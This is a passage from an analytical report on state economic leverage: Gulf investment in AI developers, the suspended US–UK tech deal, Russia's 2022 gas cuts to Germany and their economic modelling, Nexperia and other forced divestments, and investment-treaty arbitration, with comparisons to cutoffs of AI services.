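The five biggest Gulf investors kept investing during the war, spending almost $26 billion from March to May, and only QIA slowed down (Hancock (2026), *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict would curtail the Gulf’s …*). Seven Gulf funds had invested $119 billion in 2025, or about $30 billion a quarter, according to an estimate cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. The wartime figure covers fewer funds, so the pace of investment looks normal. Semafor reports that deals involving OpenAI and Anthropic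 were among those that went ahead. QIA also invested in Anthropic in May, despite its slowdown.

Investors' longer-term plans may matter more to American companies that hope for Gulf money. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which has almost $1 trillion, adopted a five-year strategy in April that favours the domestic economy. American developers could therefore lose some future Saudi investment even if the two governments have no quarrel.

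### The suspended technology agreement with Britain

The United States made the clearest attempt to use promised investment as leverage. In September 2025 it signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain, an informal memorandum on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Alongside the deal, American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain, mostly in AI infrastructure. Microsoft pledged £22 billion of this and Google £5 billion, according to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*.

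British officials confirmed on 16 December 2025 that Washington had paused its technology deal with Britain. American officials were unhappy with Britain's online safety rules, food import restrictions and digital services tax, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). The 2% tax raises about £800 million a year, and the British government had just decided to keep it. One British official called the pause "hardball negotiating" and promised to stand firm (City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*).

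The threat was smaller than the headlines suggested. The £31 billion consisted of private commitments, as TechInformed notes, and pausing an informal memorandum between governments did not legally prevent Microsoft from building data centres. Britain would also not have received the full £31 billion, since much of data centre spending goes on imported chips. If a tenth of it had become a lasting gain for the British economy, that would equal about four years of revenue from the tax.

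Talks on the technology deal restarted in February 2026. By late October they had only partly revived it, and the two sides had still not agreed on the tax and online safety, according to Kirkwood (2026), *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. Meanwhile, in June, Britain's business secretary, Peter Kyle, had suggested a similar agreement with the EU (Martuscelli (2026), *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

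In August the British government signalled that it might reconsider the tax, but by then Trump had threatened a 100% tariff and his administration had warned that this was "not a bluff" (Ventura (2026), *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats also assured American officials that he would not target American technology companies (PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026)). The pause may have added to the pressure, but Britain went eight months without making a concession on the tax, which suggests that the pause alone would not have been enough.

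### How quickly each kind of pressure works

A funder that pays for a service as it runs can stop that service within days, as happened when Washington closed Ukraine's satellite imagery accounts. Most funders of AI infrastructure have paid in advance, so their options are slower.

| Funder's action | When it hurts | Known use for political or commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Taking money from a borrower's account | Days | The World Bank froze Chad's account in 2006; no known data centre case |
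| Stopping payments on an unfinished project | Weeks or months | CDB threatened this in Argentina, successfully |
| Demanding early repayment | Days for the demand, years to collect | No known data centre case |
| Voting against management | Rarely, with a small stake | No known case by a Gulf fund at an American AI developer |
| Refusing the next funding round | Months for a weak company, years for a rich one | No known case by a Gulf fund at an American AI developer |
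| Suspending promised investment or cooperation | Years, unless the target needs it sooner | The United States against Britain, with little success |

The successful threat in Argentina concerned a project the government still wanted the lender to finance. Washington had a similar advantage over the UAE when it held back chips until the UAE promised matching investment, because the Emirati data centres were useless without the chips. Once a data centre is finished and paid for, a lender or investor has much less to withhold, unless the owner needs money to expand it or replace its chips. AI chips age within a few years, so the owner of a data centre will need new financing sooner than the owner of a port or railway.

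## Russian gas supplies to Germany, 2021 to 2023

The Russian state company Gazprom could stop more than half of Germany's gas imports, whereas a lender or shareholder usually cannot shut down a finished data centre. Gazprom also owned storage that Germany would need if deliveries stopped, and in 2021 it left that storage almost empty. In 2022 Russia cut its direct deliveries to zero in stages. Economists forecast the damage beforehand and measured it afterwards, so the evidence is much better than for any cutoff of AI services. Losing the gas was very expensive for Germany, but the country did not run out of gas or stop supporting Ukraine.

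### Germany's dependence before the war

Before the invasion of Ukraine, Germany got about 55% of its gas from Russia, and gas supplied more than a quarter of its energy. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) explains that Russian gas was harder to replace than Russian oil or coal. It came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminal of its own for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which travels by ship.

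Gazprom stopped supplying Ukraine in January 2006 and again in January 2009, in disputes over prices and debts. The second dispute kept gas from much of south-eastern Europe for about two weeks. German officials gave more weight to their own country's experience. In October 2021 they concluded that Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline under the Baltic Sea, would not endanger Germany's supply. *Germany ignored warnings of Russian gas blackmail only months before war* (Stickings, 2022) quotes their view that Russian deliveries had been reliable for decades, "including in times of political tension". They also thought Gazprom had no economic interest in stopping exports. Poland and others feared that Gazprom would stop them, but the German officials said these critics had offered no concrete evidence.

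### The empty storage of 2021

Germany has the largest gas storage capacity in the EU, which it uses mainly to meet demand on very cold days. The biggest site, at Rehden in Lower Saxony, accounts for about a sixth of that capacity. Gazprom acquired it in 2015 in an asset swap with Wintershall, then a subsidiary of the chemical company BASF. Rehden later became one of the main symbols of Germany's energy dependence on Russia, according to the Warsaw research institute OSW.

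Companies normally fill their gas storage in summer. On 22 August 2021, Gazprom's storage site at Rehden was 4% full, whereas Gazprom's main European sites had been about 90% full in August 2019. Rehden never got above 10% before winter, although most other companies had filled their sites satisfactorily or better, according to *Gasspeicher* (2021), a December memo from the German economics ministry (BMWi). At 90% full, Rehden would have held roughly 33 terawatt-hours (TWh) more, enough for about eight days of German gas consumption in a cold December.

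The ministry's officials could not tell whether Gazprom was doing this on purpose. In an earlier memo, BMWi's *Füllstände der Gasspeicher* (2021), they told the minister on 6 August that Russia might be creating a shortage to force Nord Stream 2 into use before regulators had approved it. Gazprom could have filled its German sites by booking more pipeline capacity through Ukraine, and it had not. But the officials did not rule out a purely commercial decision, since gas was expensive and traders saw little profit in storing it. Their memo is much more tentative than a report in the Kyiv Independent, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, that Chancellor Angela Merkel knew Russia intended to blackmail Europe and concealed it.

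There was some evidence that Russia was not withholding gas deliberately. German intelligence and gas companies had suggested that Russia could not export more that summer because an accident had damaged a Siberian processing plant and Russia was refilling its own storage after a cold winter. By late October Russia's storage was well filled, and Putin ordered Gazprom to start filling its European sites from 8 November. Yet Łoskot-Strachota (2021) found in *Russian gas on the EU market* that Russian exports to Europe on 9 November were still more than a third lower than a year earlier. In January the International Energy Agency estimated that Russia could raise its deliveries by at least a third (*Europe and the world need to draw the right lessons from today's*, 2022).

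Technical problems probably explain part of the summer shortage, but they do not explain the winter shortage well, because prices were very high then and Gazprom had spare pipeline capacity. Putin had also said that Gazprom could send another 17.5 billion cubic metres "the day after" German regulators approved Nord Stream 2, which was close to a demand. Germany never approved it, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz withdrew the favourable assessment of the pipeline two days before Russia invaded Ukraine.

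In December 2021, German officials still rejected making companies fill their gas storage because a compulsory reserve might cost gas users billions of euros a year. After the invasion of Ukraine, the government required every site to be 80% full by 1 October and 90% full by 1 November. In May 2022, the German energy regulator, which by then had temporary control of Gazprom's German subsidiary, began putting gas into the Rehden storage site (S&P Global, 2022).

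### The cuts of 2022

Russia reduced supplies in steps from the spring. Reuters' *Russia's Gazprom tightens squeeze on gas flow to Europe* (2022) and the news site Rappler reported some of Russia's explanations for the cuts at the time.

| Date in 2022 | What Russia did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Ordered foreign buyers to pay in roubles | Western governments had frozen Russian assets |
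| Late April | Stopped supplying Poland and Bulgaria | They refused to pay in roubles |
| May | Stopped using the Yamal pipeline through Poland to Germany | Polish sanctions on the pipeline company |
| 16 June | Cut Nord Stream 1, the main direct pipeline to Germany, to about 40% of normal, or 65 million cubic metres a day | Sanctions had delayed the return of a Siemens turbine |
| 27 July | Cut it to about 20%, or 33 million cubic metres a day | Another turbine was worn out |
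| 31 August | Stopped it, supposedly for three days | Maintenance |
| 2 September | Cancelled the restart | A newly discovered fault |

On 26 September, explosions destroyed both pipes of Nord Stream 1 and one of the two pipes of Nord Stream 2.

Gazprom's technical explanations were weak. The head of the German regulator called the August stoppage technically incomprehensible, according to DW's *Nord Stream 1* (2022). *Russia in a gas war with Europe* (Menkiszak and Wiśniewska, 2022) points out that Moscow itself was refusing to hand over the customs documents for the missing turbine. Gazprom could also have sent the gas through Ukraine or Poland, where it had spare capacity.

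Russia's order to pay for gas in roubles was its clearest demand, and buyers could meet it fairly easily by paying euros to Gazprombank, a Russian bank that converted them. Several German importers accepted this arrangement and kept receiving gas. Moll and colleagues note that the arrangement contradicted the contracts and risked undermining financial sanctions, and that European governments were reluctant to tell companies what to do.

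Russia attached no formal demand to the Nord Stream cuts. Menkiszak and Wiśniewska thought it wanted to keep Europe from filling its storage before winter, and then obtain political and economic concessions in return for restoring part of the supply. Russia was also offering to open Nord Stream 2. But Gazprom was claiming force majeure to avoid paying its customers damages, and it could hardly do that while openly asking for political concessions. The force majeure claim made the threat deniable, but it also left Germany without a clear offer it could accept.

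### Forecasts of the damage

On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks into the war, Bachmann, Baqaee and seven other economists published *What if?*, a forecast of how Germany's economy would be affected if Russian energy supplies stopped at once. They expected output to be 0.5% to 3% lower in the short run than it would otherwise have been.

Their result depends on how easily an economy can use something else in place of gas. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero if every product needs a fixed amount of gas, like a recipe in which no ingredient can change. Suppose gas accounts for a share α of the value of all inputs, the country keeps a fraction g of its gas, and it has as much labour and machinery as before. In the simplest version of the model, the fraction of output that remains is

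$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \left(\alpha\, g^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + 1 - \alpha\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Gas made up about 1% of inputs in Germany. The effect of losing 20% of it depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between gas and other inputs. If σ is zero, output also falls by 20%, however cheap gas normally is. If σ is only 0.05, output falls by 2.7%, and if σ is 1, it falls by 0.2%. A little flexibility helps so much because the scarce gas can go to the users who need it most, while others turn down the heating or buy products made elsewhere.

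The economists also ran a larger model with forty countries and thirty industries to see whether a gas shortage would lead to shortages of glass, then bottles, then medicines. A simple check on such models uses gas's share of national spending. They assumed that gas imports would fall by 30% and that this share would rise from 1.2% to 4.8%, an average of 3%. Multiplying that average by the logarithm of the fall, about 0.36, gives a loss of roughly 1%. The largest loss in their main results was 2.3%, which they rounded up to 3% because the model left out some effects, such as job losses caused by households cutting their other spending.

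Other forecasts were much worse. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12% or slightly more. BASF's chief executive, Martin Brudermüller, asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy, and Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work". Moll and colleagues suggest that the high estimates served the interests of companies that had bet on Russian gas. This is plausible for some of the estimates, but Germany's central bank, which had made no such bet, predicted a loss of 5.1%.

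### How Germany replaced the gas

The German economy grew by almost 2% in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter, and then stagnated. Moll and Schularick helped write the original forecast, so they were judging their own work when they concluded that it had held up. Still, the evidence rules out the worst predictions, because a 12% loss would mean that Germany had been heading for growth of about 12% without the gas cut.

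The estimates of 5% or 6% are harder to dismiss, because they concerned a sudden stop in spring, and Germany kept receiving Russian gas until the end of August. Moll and colleagues respond that Germany imported about 100 TWh of Russian gas from April to August and had about 160 TWh in storage at the end of the winter. Without those imports, it would still have had 60 TWh, a quarter of its storage capacity. An earlier stop therefore probably would not have caused a physical shortage, but they acknowledge that it would probably have raised prices sooner and further, so it could have cost more.

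From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its usual consumption. Extra imports from other countries, mainly Norway, equalled 33% of usual consumption, and Germany used about 20% less gas than usual. Together these exceeded the loss because Germany also had to store more gas than usual, partly to fill the sites that Gazprom had left empty. Most of the extra liquefied natural gas came through terminals in neighbouring countries because Germany's first terminal did not open until mid-December 2022.

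Industry used 26% less gas and households 17% less. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by nearly 20%, but production in other industries fell only slightly. BASF made much less ammonia at its main German plant and replaced the lost output with ammonia from its American plant and other suppliers. These imports kept German factories supplied with ammonia but did not help the workers who had made it in Germany.

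OSW's *Germany* (2023) lists mild weather among the reasons the country avoided a shortage. Moll and colleagues calculate that temperature accounted for only 18 of the 142 TWh Germany saved in 2022. Germany also had some bad luck, because repairs to French nuclear reactors and a drought kept Europe's power stations from using less gas.

The wholesale price of gas rose from less than €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021 to €315.9 in late August 2022, according to the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2023). The average price fell from €127.1 in 2022 to €41 in 2023 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2024).

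The government helped customers pay for gas without removing their reason to save it. Suppose a household normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and its price per kilowatt-hour rose from 5 to 25 cents, raising its annual bill from €500 to €2,500. The government paid the difference between the new price and 12 cents on 80% of the household's past consumption, or €1,040. The household received this amount even if it used less gas, so it still saved 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it didn't use. A price cap of 12 cents would have reduced that saving to 12 cents. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that the forecast had proved right but thought good policy had been essential to the result.

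In autumn 2022 the German government authorised up to €200 billion of borrowing for energy relief, though it spent far less because prices fell. It also nationalised Uniper, a large gas importer. Gas's share of national spending rose from about 1% to a peak of about 4%. Real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since 1950, although gas was not the only cause.

### What Russia gained from the cuts

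The cuts did not change Germany's policy of supporting Ukraine, if that was Russia's aim. Germany kept its sanctions on Russia and refused to open the surviving pipe of Nord Stream 2. In January 2023, during its first winter without direct Russian deliveries, it agreed to send Ukraine battle tanks.

Russia imposed large costs and for a time profited, because high prices helped it earn record export revenues in 2022. But it lost its biggest European customer. Russia supplied 52% of Germany's gas imports in 2021 and 22% in 2022, according to OE Digital's *German 2022 Gas Imports Fell 12.3%. Norway Helped Replace Russia*. It has delivered none since, and in 2026 MOZ's *Energieversorgung* still described a restart as unlikely.

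Russia probably gained more from Germany's fear of losing Russian gas than from the cut itself. In spring 2022 the German government kept buying the gas because it expected that stopping would be disastrous. Moll and colleagues, who favoured a tougher policy, add that many people thought the government also took a softer line on weapons and sanctions for fear of retaliation. Germany had other reasons for caution, including the risk of a wider war with a nuclear power. But the fear of losing gas certainly delayed an embargo, without Russia having to make a threat.

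The evidence that fear held Germany back before 2022 is weaker. Officials who recommended Nord Stream 2 in October 2021 trusted Gazprom rather than feared it. The dependence is more likely to have affected policy through the companies that profited from cheap gas, as Hirschman's theory of trade would predict. After the invasion, ministers asked the same companies how bad a cut would be. BASF later told investors that its main plant could keep running on half its maximum gas supply. If a government asked how badly it needs a foreign AI service, the companies that have built their business on that service would likewise give a gloomy answer.

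### Gas compared with AI services

Customers use up gas, while chips and model weights are closer to equipment. The effect of losing supply therefore varies greatly between AI services.

| Supply | What a customer can keep in reserve | What happens after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | In Germany, about a quarter of a year's consumption | The reserve runs down over months |
| Access to a model on its developer's servers | Nothing | The service stops at once |
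| Rented cloud computing | Copies of data and programs, but no computing capacity | Work stops until the customer finds other machines |
| Chips | The chips already installed | They run for years, but the customer cannot expand |
| Downloaded weights | A permanent copy | The model works as before but falls behind newer ones |

Unlike gas, access to a hosted model cannot be stored. Prepaid credits are not a reserve, because the developer still has to process each request. Germany had eleven weeks between the first large cut to Nord Stream 1 and the complete stop, and a few more before the heating season, while foreign users of Fable had a few hours.

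Switching suppliers is usually easier in AI than it was for Germany in gas, because Germany had to wait for ships and terminals. But Europe got its extra LNG by outbidding Asian buyers, and if a whole country had to change AI provider at once, it might also have to outbid other buyers for scarce chips.

The German result also depended on the size of the shortfall. With gas at 1% of inputs and σ at 0.05, losing 20% of it reduces output by 2.7%, but losing 50% reduces output by about 36%. Imports from other suppliers kept Germany's shortfall near 20%. A country that lost half its AI services and could find no other supplier might suffer badly if its payroll, hospitals and factories could not work without them. If staff could go back to older software for much of the work, so that σ was 0.5, the same loss would reduce output by about 1%. The 1% estimate is probably closer for most countries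 today, but it could become too optimistic as they hand more work to AI agents. Even in a flexible economy, σ is close to zero during the first few hours of a cut.

An AI cutoff is easier to threaten than a gas cutoff for two reasons. First, a cloud company with a waiting list can rent the same chips to another customer within hours, while Gazprom had nowhere else to send most of its gas. The EU bought nearly 145 billion cubic metres from Russia in 2021, according to Deb (2022), but the Power of Siberia pipeline to China carried only about 7.5 billion in the first half of 2022. Second, a false excuse for a cutoff would be harder to expose. Pipeline operators publish their flows, so outsiders could see that Gazprom had unused routes, but cloud companies don't publish how many idle chips they have.

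The Rehden gas storage site is a closer parallel, because Germany's largest reserve against a loss of Russian gas belonged to the company most likely to cause that loss. A ministry makes the same mistake if it keeps its backups with the cloud company whose service it fears losing, or relies on that company's "sovereign" service as its fallback. Germany could at least take over Rehden and fill it with Norwegian gas, since the site can store gas from any supplier, but a seized data centre is much less useful without its operator.

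## Legal ways to unwind a foreign investment

A government can often take control of a foreign investment within a day, and the owner may wait years for compensation. But legal control doesn't give the government anything the company keeps in another country. Germany took over Gazprom's gas storage and filled it with gas from elsewhere. The Netherlands had much less success when it intervened at the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, because most of the company's chips went through a factory in China before they reached customers.

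### Nexperia and the factory in Dongguan

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as transistors and diodes, that cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese electronics company Wingtech. The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in December 2024. In late September 2025, the US extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, including Nexperia.

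The Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened in the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia on 30 September, a day after the American change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker in First Use of 1952 Law* (2025). He used the Goods Availability Act, which lets ministers give orders to keep essential goods available in an emergency. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) says he could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's supply. For up to a year, Nexperia needed his approval to move operations or dismiss executives, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025). An appeal would not have suspended the order.

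Karremans said that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech, had been improperly moving money, technology and production assets to a foreign company. Members of Nexperia's management brought a separate case before the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist court in Amsterdam, which suspended Zhang and put all but one of the shares under a trustee. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the judges saw a possible conflict of interest in the very large orders Nexperia had placed with a struggling Chinese company in which Zhang had a stake. They also found that Nexperia had broken promises to the Dutch state to change how it was run.

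The Dutch government says it acted independently of Washington. But court papers show American officials told it in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions. The evidence of a conflict of interest looks serious on its own, so American pressure probably affected the timing more than the decision to act.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia makes its silicon wafers in Hamburg and near Manchester, and sends most of them to Dongguan in southern China, where workers cut them up and package and test the chips. The head of its Chinese business said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* that about 70% of its shipments came from the Dongguan plant. Karremans could stop managers from moving the Hamburg factory's machines, but he had no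 power to lift China's export ban.

Carmakers felt the shortage within weeks. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico at the end of October and cut production in the United States and Canada. Other companies make similar chips, but a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it, so a missing part worth a few cents can delay a whole car. The Dutch head office made the shortage worse on 26 October when it stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese managers had not paid for them.

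Chip shipments began to resume after the United States and China made a trade deal in early November, in which China promised to allow Nexperia's exports again. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a response to Chinese goodwill. Taylor Wessing thinks pressure from the car industry may have played a part.

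China's export ban was coercion by the definition used here, since Beijing openly wanted the Dutch measures reversed and could end the loss at any time. The ban partly succeeded. The Dutch government gave up its order after seven weeks, but the court's measures stayed in force, and the government said it could not interfere with them. An independent court can make a government harder to coerce, because ministers can't reverse the court's decisions.

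Nexperia remained split after the order ended. Its Chinese business, which was getting no wafers from Europe, began looking for other suppliers in the last quarter of 2025, and by September 2026 it had rebuilt a separate supply chain and restarted work at Dongguan. A court there froze 2.1 billion yuan ($300 million) of Nexperia's assets at Wingtech's request, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle*. Wingtech is also claiming 8 billion yuan in damages from Nexperia and others for carrying out the Dutch measures (China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026)).

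Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reports that the Dutch side could not get financial data on its own Chinese subsidiaries. In November the Dutch side sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of those subsidiaries for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain, but Wingtech denies all the allegations (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026)).

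In mid-November the Enterprise Chamber placed new limits on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia. By then, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value since the start of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. They deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they proposed it (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). In practice the company has already split. The Netherlands achieved one of its aims, keeping the technology and factories in Europe, but caused the shortage that the order was meant to prevent.

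### Tools for removing an owner

The Goods Availability Act is unusual. Most governments would instead use one of the tools below, which differ mainly in what the state must show and whether it can later give the investment back.

| Tool | Example | What the government has to find | When the owner loses control | Who compensates the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sale after screening | United States and MineOne, 2024 | A threat to national security | Within months | The buyer |
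| Trusteeship | Germany and Gazprom Germania, April 2022 | A danger to public order or energy supply | The same day | Nobody at first, because the owner keeps the shares |
| Nationalisation | Germany and Gazprom Germania, November 2022 | That milder measures will not secure supply | The same day | The state, if the shares are worth anything |
| Temporary management | Russia against Fortum and Uniper, 2023 | Unfriendly acts by a foreign state | The same day | Nobody |
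| Reversal of an acquisition | China and Manus, 2026 | A possible effect on national security | Weeks or months | The seller or a new buyer |

#### Screening and forced sale

Investment screening laws let a government block a foreign purchase or undo it afterwards. According to Gáspár-Szilágyi's *When the Dragon comes Home to Roost*, 21 of the EU's 27 members have such laws. The Dutch law reaches back only to September 2020, so it does not cover Wingtech's earlier purchase of Nexperia.

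In the United States, an interagency committee called CFIUS reviews foreign purchases. The president can order a sale only if there is credible evidence that the foreign owner might threaten national security and no other law is adequate to deal with the threat. Courts can't review the president's findings, although an appeals court ruled in 2014 that owners must be allowed to see and answer the unclassified evidence.

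In June 2022 MineOne, a company with mostly Chinese owners, bought land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. It filled the site with specialised computers for mining cryptocurrency. It had not told CFIUS, which learned of the purchase from a member of the public. President Biden's order of 13 May 2024 gave MineOne 90 days to remove its equipment and 120 days to sell the land. The government was worried about spying on the base and had no reason to keep the computers running. But a host country that depended on a foreign data centre would have to find a buyer able to operate it.

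Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives officials longer to act. The minister must be satisfied that a deal has created a risk to national security, and must choose a remedy that is necessary and proportionate. Buyers must report deals in seventeen sensitive sectors, including AI and data infrastructure. A full review takes up to 105 working days, or longer if both sides agree. The government can reopen an unreported deal up to five years after it closes, about as long as an AI chip stays useful.

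The best-known order under the British Act was also against Nexperia. In November 2022 the government ordered the company to sell at least 86% of a chip factory in Newport, Wales, that it had taken over in July 2021. Nexperia sold the factory to the American company Vishay for $177 million in March 2024, sixteen months after the order. Nexperia had reportedly paid about £63 million for it, though it had also invested in the plant. A forced seller can avoid the usual poor price if it has a long deadline and the plant can run without it.

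#### Trusteeship and nationalisation

At the end of March 2022, Gazprom tried to transfer its German subsidiary, Gazprom Germania, to an obscure Russian company that planned to close it down. The subsidiary traded gas and owned pipelines and storage, including a site at Rehden that Gazprom had left almost empty. On 4 April the German government used its foreign trade law to appoint the energy regulator as trustee. The regulator could dismiss managers and vote the shares, while Gazprom remained the legal owner.

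In May Russia sanctioned Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries, so they could no longer get Russian gas. The economics minister, Robert Habeck, expected Germany to lose about 3% of its Russian supplies and to replace them on the market at a higher price. As with Nexperia, the government had taken over the local company and the other side stopped supplying it. Unlike the carmakers, Germany did not have to test a replacement first.

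The replacement gas was so expensive that the company, by then renamed SEFE, needed billions of euros in state loans. Germany nationalised it on 14 November. German law provides for compensation, but shares in a company that would have collapsed without state money are worth very little. The takeover kept a large supplier in business and gave Germany control of the storage. It also cost taxpayers a great deal, and a government that had to run a data centre without its supplier's help could face high costs too.

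#### Temporary management

Russia copied the German method and used it to retaliate. President Putin's decree of 25 April 2023 let the state property agency manage the assets of owners from "unfriendly" countries if those countries took Russian property or threatened to. He immediately applied it to the Russian power companies owned by Fortum, which is majority-owned by the Finnish state, and Uniper, which Germany had just nationalised. The agency got all the owners' powers except the right to sell, and it replaced the managers. Fortum wrote off €1.7 billion.

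Russian officials said the change was temporary and did not affect ownership. Temporary management is better suited than nationalisation to coercion, because the state can still return the company in exchange for a concession. The Kremlin also described the decree as a way to build up assets it could use to respond to further Western seizures. However, Russia did not get Gazprom Germania back. Russia could keep the power stations operating after taking them because local staff already ran them and they burned Russian fuel.

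### China reverses Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or coding on its own. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 after laying off Chinese staff (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion that December and said the deal complied fully with the law.

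China began investigating almost immediately and ordered the companies to undo the deal in spring 2026. Its foreign investment review rules, in force since 2021, cover deals that affect or may affect national security. Officials can order a foreign buyer to dispose of what it has bought and restore the situation that existed before the deal, and the buyer can't appeal.

By June Meta had blocked Manus from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product. The founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It said it would delete what some users had created since Meta's purchase, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026)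 calls the separation a rare reversal of a major cross-border technology deal.

A government can undo a deal outside its territory if the buyer has enough to lose inside it. Meta, an American company, gave up Manus, a Singaporean one, because of a Chinese order. Meta's apps are blocked in China, but in 2024 it earned about $18 billion from advertisers there who want to reach customers abroad, nine times what it paid for Manus. Complying therefore made sense even if Meta thought the order was unlawful. Manus's founders and original technology also came from China.

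Beijing's order was mostly an attempt to deny the United States the technology and the people who made it. There is no public sign that Beijing offered to approve the deal in return for something else. The order may have come too late to keep everything from Meta. Meta could return shares and customer records, but its engineers had worked with the product for several months and could not return what they had learned. If Meta had bought a developer of large models, officials would also have had to verify that it had deleted every copy of the weights, which is very hard to do.

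### What an investor can claim

Investment treaties, most of which are between two countries, give foreign investors some protection. They typically allow a state to take an investment only for a public purpose, without discrimination, through a proper legal process, and with compensation at market value. These conditions also apply to indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps the asset but government measures destroy its value. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* gives the outright seizure of AI servers as an example of direct expropriation. Investors can usually bring a claim to international arbitrators instead of relying on the host country's courts.

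The United States has an investment treaty with Bahrain but not with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. To get treaty protection, an American operator in Abu Dhabi might therefore have to invest through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the UAE. It could also ask the US government for help, which would probably be quicker.

A state can owe compensation even when its security measure is lawful. In 2023 Denmark ordered the telephone company TDC Net to remove Huawei equipment from a central network. In June 2026 a Danish appeals court ruled that the order was legal but was also expropriation under Danish law, and that the state had to pay 80 million kroner (B.T.'s *Staten skal betale 80 millioner til TDC for at fjerne Huawei-udstyr* (2026)). The company had asked for 195 million, but the court thought its calculation too uncertain. The ruling shows that a company may recover part of its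 loss in a national court within about three years.

#### The security exception

Many investment treaties let a state protect its "essential security interests", and the exact wording can determine whether the state must compensate investors. In 2005 Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders, leased satellite capacity from Antrix, a state-owned company. India cancelled the lease in 2011, saying its armed forces and other public services needed the radio frequencies. Two groups of shareholders brought claims over the cancellation under different treaties.

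India's treaty with Mauritius exempted action "directed to" protecting essential security. The arbitrators decided that 60% of the cancellation met this test, so India had to compensate the Mauritian shareholders only for the other 40%. India's treaty with Germany exempted measures only "to the extent necessary" for that purpose. When Deutsche Telekom brought a case under that treaty, the arbitrators rejected India's defence completely because the decision had served several purposes and India had not shown that it was necessary.

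Suppose a host country takes over a foreign data centre worth $2 billion and says its army needs 60% of the computing power. Under the first treaty, it might owe $800 million if the arbitrators followed the first award. Under the second treaty, it might owe the full $2 billion unless it could prove it had no milder way to get the computing power, such as renting it. Results are hard to predict, since White & Case also cite a case in which arbitrators largely deferred to Canada's judgement of its own security.

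#### Huawei's claim against Sweden

The most important pending case for technology investors is Huawei's treaty claim against Sweden. In October 2020, Sweden's telecoms regulator excluded Huawei's equipment from the country's 5G networks. Huawei lost in the Swedish courts, then filed the treaty claim on 7 January 2022 for 5.2 billion kronor (about $569 million), alleging indirect expropriation and unfair and discriminatory treatment (UNCTAD's *Sweden*).

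The arbitrators heard the case in London in November and December 2024. They let each side file up to 135,000 words of further argument by May 2025, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024), and the last submissions on costs were due that June. The arbitration was still under way when Cappelin (2026) reviewed it for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs in *Can Sweden’s new public procurement legislation mitigate “China risk”?*

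A victory for Huawei could affect a law that the European Commission proposed in January 2026 to exclude high-risk suppliers from digital infrastructure. Schreuer (2026), in *European Legislation and Obligations under Public International Law*, argues that EU members that applied the law would still be bound by their investment treaties with China. Every member except Ireland has such a treaty, and most of the treaties protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after a country withdraws (EU Reporter's *EU Cybersecurity Act could expose member states to costly investment treaty claims*). A law firm that represents Huawei against Sweden commissioned the opinion, so it should be read as one side's case. But its basic point is standard international law. A state can't escape a treaty by passing a domestic law, and China never agreed to EU law.

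#### Years of arbitration and weeks of crisis

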